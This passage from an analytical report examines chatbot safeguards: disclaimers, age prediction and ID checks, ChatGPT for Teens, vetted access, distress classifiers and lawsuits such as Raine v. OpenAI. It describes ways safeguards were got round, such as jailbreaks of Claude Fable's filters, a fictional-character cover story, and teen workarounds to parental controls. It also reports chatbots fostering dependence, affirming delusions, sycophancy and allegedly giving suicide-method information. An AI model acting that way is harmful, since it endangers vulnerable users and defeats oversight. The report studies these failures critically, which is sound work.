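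None of this research randomly assigned attached users to get reminders or not, so neither the harm nor the benefit is proven. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't want to abolish reminders. They want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them (MSUToday, 2026). They think the risk is greater when someone has come to the chatbot out of loneliness than in a less emotional conversation, which suggests pausing reminders at certain moments. A company would then have to detect those moments, and it would sometimes make mistakes.

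### Breaks, habituation and months of use

A break reminder doesn't depend on changing what users believe about the chatbot, but it is easy to ignore. There is little direct trial evidence on whether it shortens conversations. With companion chatbots, it may also have to compete with the chatbot's appeals for attention. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that often expressed needs of their own, including one that constantly asked a user to reassure him that she loved him. A reminder to take a break seems a weak response to such appeals. Training the companion not to plead for attention would address the cause, though this would need its own trial.

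The experiments on other notices were short. Participants in Gallegos and colleagues' study read one message. Half of Bo and colleagues' participants finished in under ten minutes, and the typical participant in Kim and colleagues' trial took about twenty minutes. By contrast, someone who opens a chatbot ten times a day would see a fixed notice 3,650 times in a year.

People generally pay less attention to a warning as it repeats, which is called *habituation*. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cites this effect for computer security warnings. Its own study used a browser extension to show warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude for about a week. That is longer than a twenty-minute trial but too short to show what happens over months of use, and the study's measures don't establish whether people changed their behaviour.

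Users will probably become severely habituated to a notice that appears under every answer. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, the warning is unnecessary 19 times out of 20, and users learn that nothing bad happens when they ignore it. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely, or varying them within the conversation. Showing them only when errors are likely again requires a way to predict errors.

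Short trials could also miss benefits, for example if users only take a warning seriously after a chatbot's mistake has misled them. Longer trials are feasible. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes one that randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of a chatbot for 28 days, and a company could test its notices in the same way.

### Do disclaimers mainly shift liability?

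A common objection is that disclaimers exist to protect companies, giving them a legal defence while leaving users to check everything. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants read the hedges this way, including one who thought the system expressed uncertainty to "absolve it of responsibility".

A company's motive doesn't settle whether its notice works, because a sentence written by a lawyer could still make someone check an answer. The objection is more convincing as a point about incentives. If a notice protects the company just by being there, the company has little reason to find out whether anyone reads it. It may even have reason to avoid the notices that work best. In Kim and colleagues' trial, first-person hedges improved accuracy the most but reduced people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect on accuracy but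 didn't reduce that desire, so a company that chose its wording to please customers would choose them.

The medical audit doesn't fit the objection so well. If fear of lawsuits produced models' disclaimers, we would expect plenty of them in replies about drug interactions and emergencies. Across all the models, they appeared in only 2.5% of replies about medication and 4.8% of replies about emergencies, compared with 12.6% for mental health and 14.1% for symptoms and treatment. They have almost disappeared from the newest models' replies. Companies may be relying on their terms of service and interface notices for legal cover instead, in which case losing the model's own disclaimers would not weaken their legal defense.

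## Limiting who may use a chatbot: age checks and vetted access

Companies show most disclaimers to everyone, but an audience limit lets a company set different rules for different people. The main argument for these limits is that they spare adults a restriction meant for children. That only works if the company can tell who is a child. If it gets a user's age wrong, it may give a child the adult version or an adult the child's version.

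### Four ways to check age

The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth at sign-up. This reveals very little about the user and works for teenagers who tell the truth, but a 13-year-old who wants the adult version can get it by typing a different year.

*Age prediction* estimates someone's age from how they use their account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals that ChatGPT's system uses, including the account's age, the times of day when the person is active, their usage over time and their stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they talk about. The user doesn't have to provide a photo or a document, and the system may catch someone who lied about their age at sign-up. However, the company has to analyse people's habits and conversations, which reduces their privacy. The signals are also indirect, so a teacher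 who asks about homework every evening might be mistaken for a minor.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested chatbots with prompts that stated or hinted at the user's age. The chatbots could estimate age but took no action when the user was a child, which contradicted the companies' own policies. An age estimate protects a child only if the company has connected it to the system that sets the account's rules.

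*Facial age estimation* uses software to guess a person's age from a photo or video. NIST, the US government's standards institute, runs a continuing test of these programs. In 2014, the best one had an average error of 4.3 years. By October 2024, the company Idemia had reduced the average error to about 2.75 years on photos from applications and border crossings, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. For 13- to 16-year-olds, Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* gives a best average error of 1.88 years. These may no longer be the best results, because NIST has kept adding programs, including two described in Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

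An average error of two or three years is too large to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds reliably. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average size of 2.75 years, the software would judge about 39% of people who had just turned 17 to be 18 or over.

Shops have a similar problem with alcohol, and staff in some of them follow a rule called Challenge 25, asking anyone who looks under 25 for ID. NIST applies the same principle to software. On the bell-curve assumption, this wider margin would let only about 1% of people who had just turned 17 pass without ID, but it would also require ID from about 93% of 20-year-olds.

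Real programs let more minors through than we would expect from the bell curve. Biometric Update reports that in NIST's May 2024 results, the programs passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of underage people as 25 or over on application photos. On border photos, which tend to be lower quality, even the best program passed 13.0%. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom could well be even harder to judge.

An identity document gives an exact date of birth, so most of the remaining errors come from forged or borrowed documents. Requiring one also shuts out adults who have no suitable ID or don't want to share it. OpenAI sends users to a company called Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If someone uploads an ID, Persona checks that the selfie matches the photo on it, which makes it harder for a teenager to use a parent's passport.

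According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. This reduces the loss of privacy, but users still have to trust another company with images of their face and perhaps their passport. Once users verify their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account. Most adults who want the full version therefore have to let either OpenAI analyze how they use the product or Persona examine their face.

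### Age prediction and "adult mode"

OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was working on a way to identify teenagers automatically. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* links this to the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped enable his suicide. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, a feature later known as "adult mode". When people asked how OpenAI would keep children out, the company told Fortune (2025) that it would give the under-18 version to anyone whose age it couldn't confidently confirm.

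OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. The system gave accounts it judged to belong to minors extra protection from content such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and sexual role-play. Adults could appeal with a selfie. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the annoyance of adults who soon had to do this, giving up privacy to escape restrictions that should never have applied to them. These complaints show that the system wrongly restricts some adults, but they aren't enough to estimate how many.

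The system also made the opposite error, classing minors as adults. In March, The Wall Street Journal reported that this had "at times" happened to about 12% of minors, and that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same 12% without the qualifier "at times". Both articles rely on the Journal, so they don't independently confirm the figure.

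The Journal also reported that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed adult mode in January. They feared that erotic chats would encourage emotional dependence and that minors would gain access. OpenAI had first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, and postponed it again in early March. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

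Coverage of the shelving gives a slightly different error rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports about 10%, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports more than 10%. These might be the Journal's figure, rounded. But The Next Web takes its 10% to mean that the system could misclassify one in ten *users*, which is different from the share of minors it classes as adults.

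Better age checks alone would not have saved adult mode. Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content and struggled to make them produce it reliably. When they trained the models on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes involving incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some investors also thought the likely revenue was too small to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation. A company that restricts content to adults still needs a model that can produce that content without producing something worse.

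### What a 12% error rate means

If 100 million minors use ChatGPT in a week and the system classes 10% to 12% of them as adults, 10 to 12 million minors get the adult version. These would be largely the same people each week, so the total wouldn't grow by that many every week. The estimate assumes that this error rate applies to all minors who use ChatGPT, including those who gave their real age at sign-up.

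The 12% and 10% figures could both be right. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, roughly the number that *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (Common Sense Media, 2026) cites for September 2026, and 100 million of them are minors. If the system misclassifies 10% of all users, it makes 100 million mistakes. If 12 million of those are minors classed as adults, the other 88 million are adults classed as minors, or 9.8% of adults. An error rate for all "users" may therefore reflect mistakes about adults much more than mistakes about children. This example is not an estimate of the real number, because it depends on one possible reading of the 10%.

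The number of adults wrongly restricted depends on a rate that OpenAI hadn't published when Engadget interviewed Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in August 2026. With the same billion users and 88% of minors correctly identified, three possible rates give these results:

| Adults wrongly classed as minors | Adults in the teen version | Adults as a share of everyone in it |
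|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% |

Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a modest error rate puts many adults in the teen version, as the formula for correct flags predicts. On these numbers, audience limits still spare most adults. Even in the last row, 810 million adults keep the full version, whereas all 900 million would lose it if the company applied the teen rules to everyone.

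OpenAI can miss fewer minors by moving more uncertain cases into the teen version, as its "safer default" does. This is reasonable if wrongly restricted adults lose little and can fix the error with a quick selfie, but less so if they can't easily appeal. According to OpenAI's help page, verification isn't available to every account, although adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them into the teen version.

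The more freedom the adult version offers, the worse it is for a minor to be placed in it by mistake. A 12% miss rate might be tolerable if the two versions differ only in how they handle violent stories, but it is much harder to defend if the adult version offers erotica. A company that expects millions of minors in its adult version therefore has to make that version reasonably safe for them, in addition to checking ages.

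Age also only roughly indicates who is at risk. Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she took her own life in early 2025, and her mother later found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The conversations don't prove that the chatbot contributed to her death, but even a perfect age check would have given her the adult version.

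### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Users enter it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system predicts they are under 18. Common Sense Media describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for these accounts; it isn't a separate model.

Many of OpenAI's changes were to the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI executive explains that it also shouldn't call itself a friend. The age check only selects who gets this behaviour, so correctly identifying a teenager does little good if the chatbot doesn't follow its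 instructions.

Common Sense Media's researchers tested both parts by posing as teenagers and sending more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. They rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play. But when a supposed teenager said their friends thought they were talking to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", as KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports.

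To test how the chatbot handled a crisis, the researchers wrote 390 mental health prompts. A panel of three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget and The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* give the results for those prompts:

| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A hotline | 33% | 23% |
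| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Language urging immediate action | 88% | 78% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If each percentage is out of 201, chance alone would produce a gap as big as the one for hotlines only about 2% of the time. The cause of the change is less clear, because OpenAI could have altered the underlying model over the same period, though Common Sense Media calls the launch a natural experiment. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts on the same dates would help separate the effect of the launch from that of any change to the model.

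It's also unclear whether the replies got worse overall. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, told NPR that crisis answers were generally shorter and had better substance. Sending a 14-year-old to a parent may sometimes be more useful than giving them a hotline number. But if the parent is part of the problem, the missing number could matter a lot. The replies also became harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level in matched tests.

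The age prediction test had a clearer result. Researchers registered accounts as adults and, over a week, sent 982 prompts containing signs that the user was a teenager, such as references to middle school and puberty. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* had found the same failure to act in February.

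This test can't measure what share of real teenagers the system misses, because the predictor uses patterns that build up over time, and a researcher pretending to be 13 for a week may not reproduce them. But a plain statement that the user is 13 shouldn't need weeks of supporting evidence. OpenAI could switch the account immediately after such a statement and let any adult who was joking appeal.

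The biggest dispute concerns alerts to parents. If a conversation suggests serious danger, ChatGPT for Teens can notify a parent who has linked accounts with their child. An employee reviews the conversation first, and OpenAI aims to send the alert within an hour. Researchers created more than a dozen linked accounts, used them to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and received no alerts. They received four in total from other accounts, which they had already used for hundreds of prompts on sensitive topics over several weeks.

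Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. In response, OpenAI told Marketplace that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). It told NPR that linking accounts doesn't take effect for several hours.

Both explanations fit the results, because the accounts that produced alerts had both a long history and plenty of time to activate. A test on accounts that had been linked for weeks but never used for sensitive topics could tell the explanations apart. Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, it is bad news for some families, since parents may link accounts because they are worried about their child that evening. Alerts were also slow in an earlier test. In November 2025, Common Sense Media found that they took from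 24 to more than 48 hours and sometimes never came.

Several other controls are easy to get round. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT helps with homework step by step instead of giving answers, but a teenager can avoid this by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. A teenager can also get round the quiet hours, when ChatGPT is meant to be unavailable, by changing the device's time zone. These controls might help a teenager who wants to use them, but are otherwise weak protection.

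Common Sense Media campaigns for stronger protection of children, so it isn't neutral. It also has some reason not to be hostile to OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that ran the tests. Its measurements are more useful than its overall rating, which depends on how much risk the raters consider acceptable.

### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, chose a simpler limit. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it capped their chat time, starting at two hours a day. Teenagers could still use its characters for other things, such as making videos and stories.

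Several families had sued the company by then. Megan Garcia filed the best-known case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. He had spent months talking to one of the service's characters, and she alleged that the product had drawn him into an abusive relationship and failed to respond properly when he mentioned suicide. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court will rule in those cases on whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

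With a ban, the company doesn't have to make a character behave well with a lonely 14-year-old, which is the hardest part of ChatGPT for Teens. But a ban also ends teenagers' harmless conversations, and it depends completely on the age check. If Character.AI mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor gets the product that the company decided was unsuitable for them, whereas a minor whom OpenAI misclassifies still gets a chatbot with ordinary safety training.

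The benefit also depends on what the banned teenagers did next, and there is little public evidence on that. Some probably stopped using companion apps, but others could have lied about their age or moved to another app. Character.AI's count of under-18s would fall in every case, so it can't show whether the ban reduced harm. Demand is widespread. Associated Press' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of US teenagers had used chatbots for companionship.

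### Vetted access to dangerous abilities

An age check lets most people in and tries to identify the minority who are too young. With vetted access, the company blocks a dangerous ability for everyone, then unlocks it for people it has checked. It can examine each applicant much more carefully because there are far fewer of them. But besides age, it has to judge whether the applicant has a legitimate reason to want the ability and can keep the account secure.

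Much can depend on that judgement. In the exploit-writing tests covered in the first section, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 92% of the time with vetted access, about 38 times its success rate without it.

Both kinds of mistake are serious when the gap is this large. A criminal who stole a vetted account would gain a lot. A competent researcher OpenAI turned down, or who never applied, would have to work with a model that almost never helps with this task. Vetting can also favour established companies over independent researchers because their credentials are easier to check.

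Anthropic's vetted partners get Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as the public Claude Fable 5 but fewer filters. The public model therefore has the same dangerous skills, and someone who gets past its filters may be able to use abilities that Anthropic meant only for its partners. A jailbreak might weaken those abilities, as it did in tests on an older Claude model, but vetting can't keep people from using them any better than the public filters do.

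Within days of the release in June 2026, the Trump administration cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, Keegan reports. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible, narrow jailbreak of Fable. According to the Wall Street Journal, talks between officials and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order. Amazon researchers said they had evaded some of Fable's restrictions with particular prompts. Anthropic played down the attack and said it could also affect other major models.

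Anthropic responded by turning off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality and so could not be sure of excluding only foreigners. Even the vetted partners lost access in June, although Anthropic had already checked them for a different purpose. The public version later returned, and Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.1, in September.

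## Gating by sentiment: detecting distress and hostility

A sentiment-based gate acts when a classifier's score for distress or hostility in the conversation is high enough. It tries to detect the user's current emotional state, which an identity check can't establish, although it can establish their age.

### From a score to a response

The simplest gate scores each message separately, so false alarms build up in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 200 harmless messages then has an 18% chance of triggering the gate at least once. In practice the errors would cluster in certain people's messages, so most people would trigger it less often, while a few, such as horror writers, would trigger it repeatedly.

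Averaging the scores prevents most of these false alarms but can hide a single serious message. If 39 messages score 0.02 and one scores 0.95, the average is only about 0.04. Both methods also miss a slow decline. Forty messages from one person that each score 0.4 never reach a threshold of 0.5, although together they should cause more concern than any one of them.

A model that reads the whole conversation can do better, and OpenAI now carries some of this information from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In its own evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a little worrying because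 a mistake in a note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent question as suspicious days later.

The company then has to choose a response. From least to most intrusive, the main options are roughly:

| Response | What happens to the user | Who else finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline notice | A banner appears and the chat continues | Nobody |
| Different model | Another model writes the reply | Nobody |
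| Ended chat | The user can't continue the thread | Nobody |
| Human review | An employee reads the conversation | A stranger |
| Alert | A parent or friend gets in touch | Someone the user knows |

The order is debatable, since some people would rather let a stranger read a conversation than lose it. Harsher responses generally need stronger evidence, as with the earlier choice between showing a notice and ending the chat.

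OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature for adults that combines several of these steps. A user nominates a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then examine the case, as they do with alerts to parents. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, without a transcript.

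Warning users before sending an alert respects their privacy and may prompt them to contact someone themselves. It also shows them which words set off an alert. Someone who dreads the resulting phone call could stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, leaving the detector with fewer signs of distress to detect.

### Why tone is a poor guide to danger

The tone of a message is an unreliable sign of risk. A grieving widow can write hundreds of despairing messages without being in any danger, and a programmer can swear at a chatbot over a broken script without being a threat to anyone. Someone who has decided to die may sound calm. As OpenAI points out, a request that looks ordinary by itself can also mean something very different after earlier signs of distress.

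The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, allege a kind of harm that a tone detector could easily have missed. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that, over three months, ChatGPT steered him from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. If they are right, much of the harm happened in conversations that would have looked like discussions of philosophy.

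The chatbot's own tone can also mislead a sentiment classifier. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy and that people he knew were trying to kill him. Telling a frightened man that he isn't crazy sounds kind, and a classifier might well score it as supportive. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the case continue alongside a related one in state court, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

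Training a chatbot to sound nicer doesn't solve this, as the experiment with a "calm" BlenderBot suggested. Anthropic ran into a related trade-off in late 2025, when it gave its newer models old conversations in which an earlier Claude might have been *sycophantic* (telling users what they wanted to hear) and checked whether the new models changed course. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, changed course 37% of the time, compared with 10% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Haiku's pushback could feel excessive in testing. Opus did very well on another test of sycophancy, so its 10% may mostly reflect how hard it is to reverse a conversation that has already gone wrong.

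Detectors in real products therefore check subject matter as well as mood. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm scans conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with local helplines. According to Anthropic's published protocol, the company designed it to detect users who may be suicidal, as well as people seeking advice about someone else in distress and fiction with strong themes of suicide.

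By that definition, a novelist who triggers the banner isn't a false positive, which is sensible because the novelist can ignore a banner. But the same flag would be very poor evidence for contacting the novelist's family. A company can't use an accuracy figure measured for one response to justify a harsher one, because the two may require detecting different things.

### Hostility and dialect

Hostility detectors can inherit the bias against African-American English found in older toxicity filters, and gating on their output then gives speakers of that dialect worse service. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages in most users' English but 0.2% in one dialect. Over 200 messages, with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% for most users and 33% for speakers of the dialect. If each alarm ends the chat, those speakers have many more conversations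 cut off by mistake.

A distress detector could also miss despair expressed in slang or dialect if its training examples are mainly in standard English. These misses would be harder to discover than false alarms, because people complain when a chatbot wrongly cuts them off but are unlikely to complain about a helpline notice they never saw. Neither OpenAI's figures from October 2025 nor Anthropic's from the following weeks give separate results by dialect. To check for such misses, a company would need people who know each dialect to label a sample of real messages, including ones the classifier didn't flag.

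Claude's ability to end abusive chats avoids some of these problems because the model decides based on the conversation so far, not one angry message. Anthropic's main reason for adding the feature was concern for the model. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* reports that the company developed it while exploring whether its models might have welfare that deserves protection, although it isn't claiming that they are sentient. The feature therefore shouldn't count as a failure just because it does little for users, but Anthropic's decision to add it isn't evidence that ending chats makes users safer.

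### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how often people show serious signs of distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives the numbers in the last column:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
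| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The categories overlap, so the rows shouldn't be added together. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

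OpenAI says these are rough estimates. If its detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce the entire 0.01% for psychosis and mania, unless OpenAI corrected for them. The company acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't publish its false positive rate or the share of real cases it catches. Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for its self-harm classifier either.

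Human review can also cover only a small part of the problem. If checking one case took ten minutes, checking 1.2 million people each week would take 200,000 hours, or about 5,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its reviewers for Trusted Contact as a small team. Fifty people working at that speed could check 12,000 cases a week, or 1% of the total. Software has to choose that 1%, so its mistakes still determine whose cases a person reviews.

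### Better replies and rerouted chats

In 2025 OpenAI changed both the model and the controls around it. It trained a new version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to distress. It also started moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o, an older model, and an automated grader compared the new GPT-5 with the previous version:

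| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies from the previous GPT-5, automated | Acceptable replies from the new GPT-5, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' results are more believable than the automated scores, because OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. A new model that failed just as often overall, but on different prompts, would score much better on such a test. The new GPT-5 probably did improve, but the jump from 27% to 92% may overstate by how much. The scores also don't represent ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations.

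The clinicians agreed with each other about whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had flipped coins. An automated score of 97% therefore measures how well the replies follow OpenAI's written rules, and some experienced clinicians would still object to a good number of them.

OpenAI also estimates that unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 65%. This measure is more relevant, but the company was adding other safeguards at the same time, so we can't use it to separate the effect of rerouting from that of training.

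Suppose the safer model gives 52% fewer bad replies about suicide, and the detector catches 80% of the conversations where this matters. Rerouting those conversations to the safer model then reduces bad replies by about 42%, while giving everyone the safer model would achieve the full 52% without a detector. Rerouting makes sense only if the safer model is worse or more expensive for ordinary conversations, or if people have a good reason to keep using the old one. It also switches models while someone is upset, which could be especially unpleasant for a person who has grown attached to the model they chose.

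In May 2026, OpenAI reported further gains from training ChatGPT to detect danger that builds up gradually. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Anthropic published the actual rates for its models in late 2025. It ran these tests without Claude's system prompt, so they mostly reflect training:

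| Suicide and self-harm test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing troubled conversations from older models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 did nearly perfectly on single messages but responded appropriately in only 56% of the longer scenarios, so testing one message at a time would have missed most of the problem. The newer models did much better, and Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research. But Anthropic wrote and graded these tests itself and has since replaced all three models. The gains also may not last, since Claude Fable 5 later got worse in some respects at handling the same subject.

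### Independent tests and what users do next

Common Sense Media, which criticised ChatGPT for Teens after testing it, was more positive about how Claude responds to users openly in crisis (Common Sense Media, 2026). Its testers used accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. When they signalled self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources, including a way to call or text the US helpline 988 from the platform. It kept to this response when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

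Even so, Common Sense Media recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support. Its testers found that Claude often misjudged whether to provide information, listen, or refer the person to someone else. The two findings are consistent because an explicit statement about suicide is relatively easy to detect and has an obvious response, but most conversations in which a lonely teenager needs good judgement never become that explicit.

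All these tests evaluate what the chatbot wrote, not whether the user called a helpline, spoke to a friend or felt any safer. Anthropic tells users on its help page that studies consistently show crisis counselling reduces distress. That may be a good reason to offer a helpline, but the banner can only help if people notice it and call, and Anthropic hasn't reported how many do.

A company could test whether its helpline notice works without much difficulty by comparing two designs. Suppose 5% of people tap the helpline link under the current design. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% with a new design, the company would need about 8,000 people in each group. By OpenAI's estimates, enough ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning to run that trial in a day, and everyone in it would still see a notice. People who tap the link may not go on to get help, and measuring the effect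 on deaths would take a vastly larger study. But the trial would still be better evidence of whether the notice works than another score for the wording of replies.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death includes unusually detailed claims about what a distress detector recorded. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, four months after Adam died. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that he mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. The complaint also alleges that the system's confidence was above 50% for 181 of those messages and above 90% for 23, according to Tech Policy Press.

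If these numbers are right, a gate with a 90% threshold would have flagged 23 messages. If the scores were also well calibrated, at least 20 of those flags should be correct. The detector may have missed other messages, but it found more than enough to justify a response.

The family alleges that ChatGPT sometimes offered Adam crisis resources but often didn't, gave him information about suicide methods, and told him how to cover up marks after an attempt. They say OpenAI's system could have stopped the conversations and did not. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on self-harm in the months before he died. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that this changed their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

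OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said in a November 2025 court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, for example by pretending he was working on a character.

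This defence bears on causation and on Adam's own conduct. It doesn't suggest that detection failed, since ChatGPT could hardly have referred him to help more than 100 times without detecting the subject. The main disagreement about the safeguards is whether OpenAI should have intervened more strongly after the tenth or fiftieth referral. The claim about the fictional character also suggests an advantage of controls outside the model. A cover story may get a chatbot to keep answering, but the company can set a separate gate to show a notice or call in a reviewer whatever reason the user gives.

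In August 2025, OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards had failed to block some content, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds and trying to make the safeguards more reliable in long conversations. A lower threshold catches content that was scored too low, but it would not help with a message that already scores above 90% and triggers no adequate response.

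The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when someone discusses methods of suicide or self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. This is much narrower than ending every sad conversation, and it would reliably stop the chatbot from giving instructions, but it could leave someone alone during a crisis. Anthropic designed Claude to stay supportive for this reason, citing evidence that people in crisis benefit from feeling heard and less isolated. Refusing to give dangerous information while continuing to talk seems better, provided the model keeps refusing. If it gives the information after an hour of pressure, the case for ending the chat becomes much stronger.

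### Flags that reach a person

Human review of flagged accounts doesn't guarantee action either. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines and some of the victims' families, alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged the attacker's account eight months earlier for planning gun violence. According to the complaints, a specialised safety team judged the threat credible and wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders overruled them and only deactivated the account. The attacker then allegedly opened another.

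OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't alert the police, and Altman has apologised. The claim that leaders overruled the safety team is unproven. If it is true, the classifier and the review process both worked, and a more accurate detector would have made no difference.

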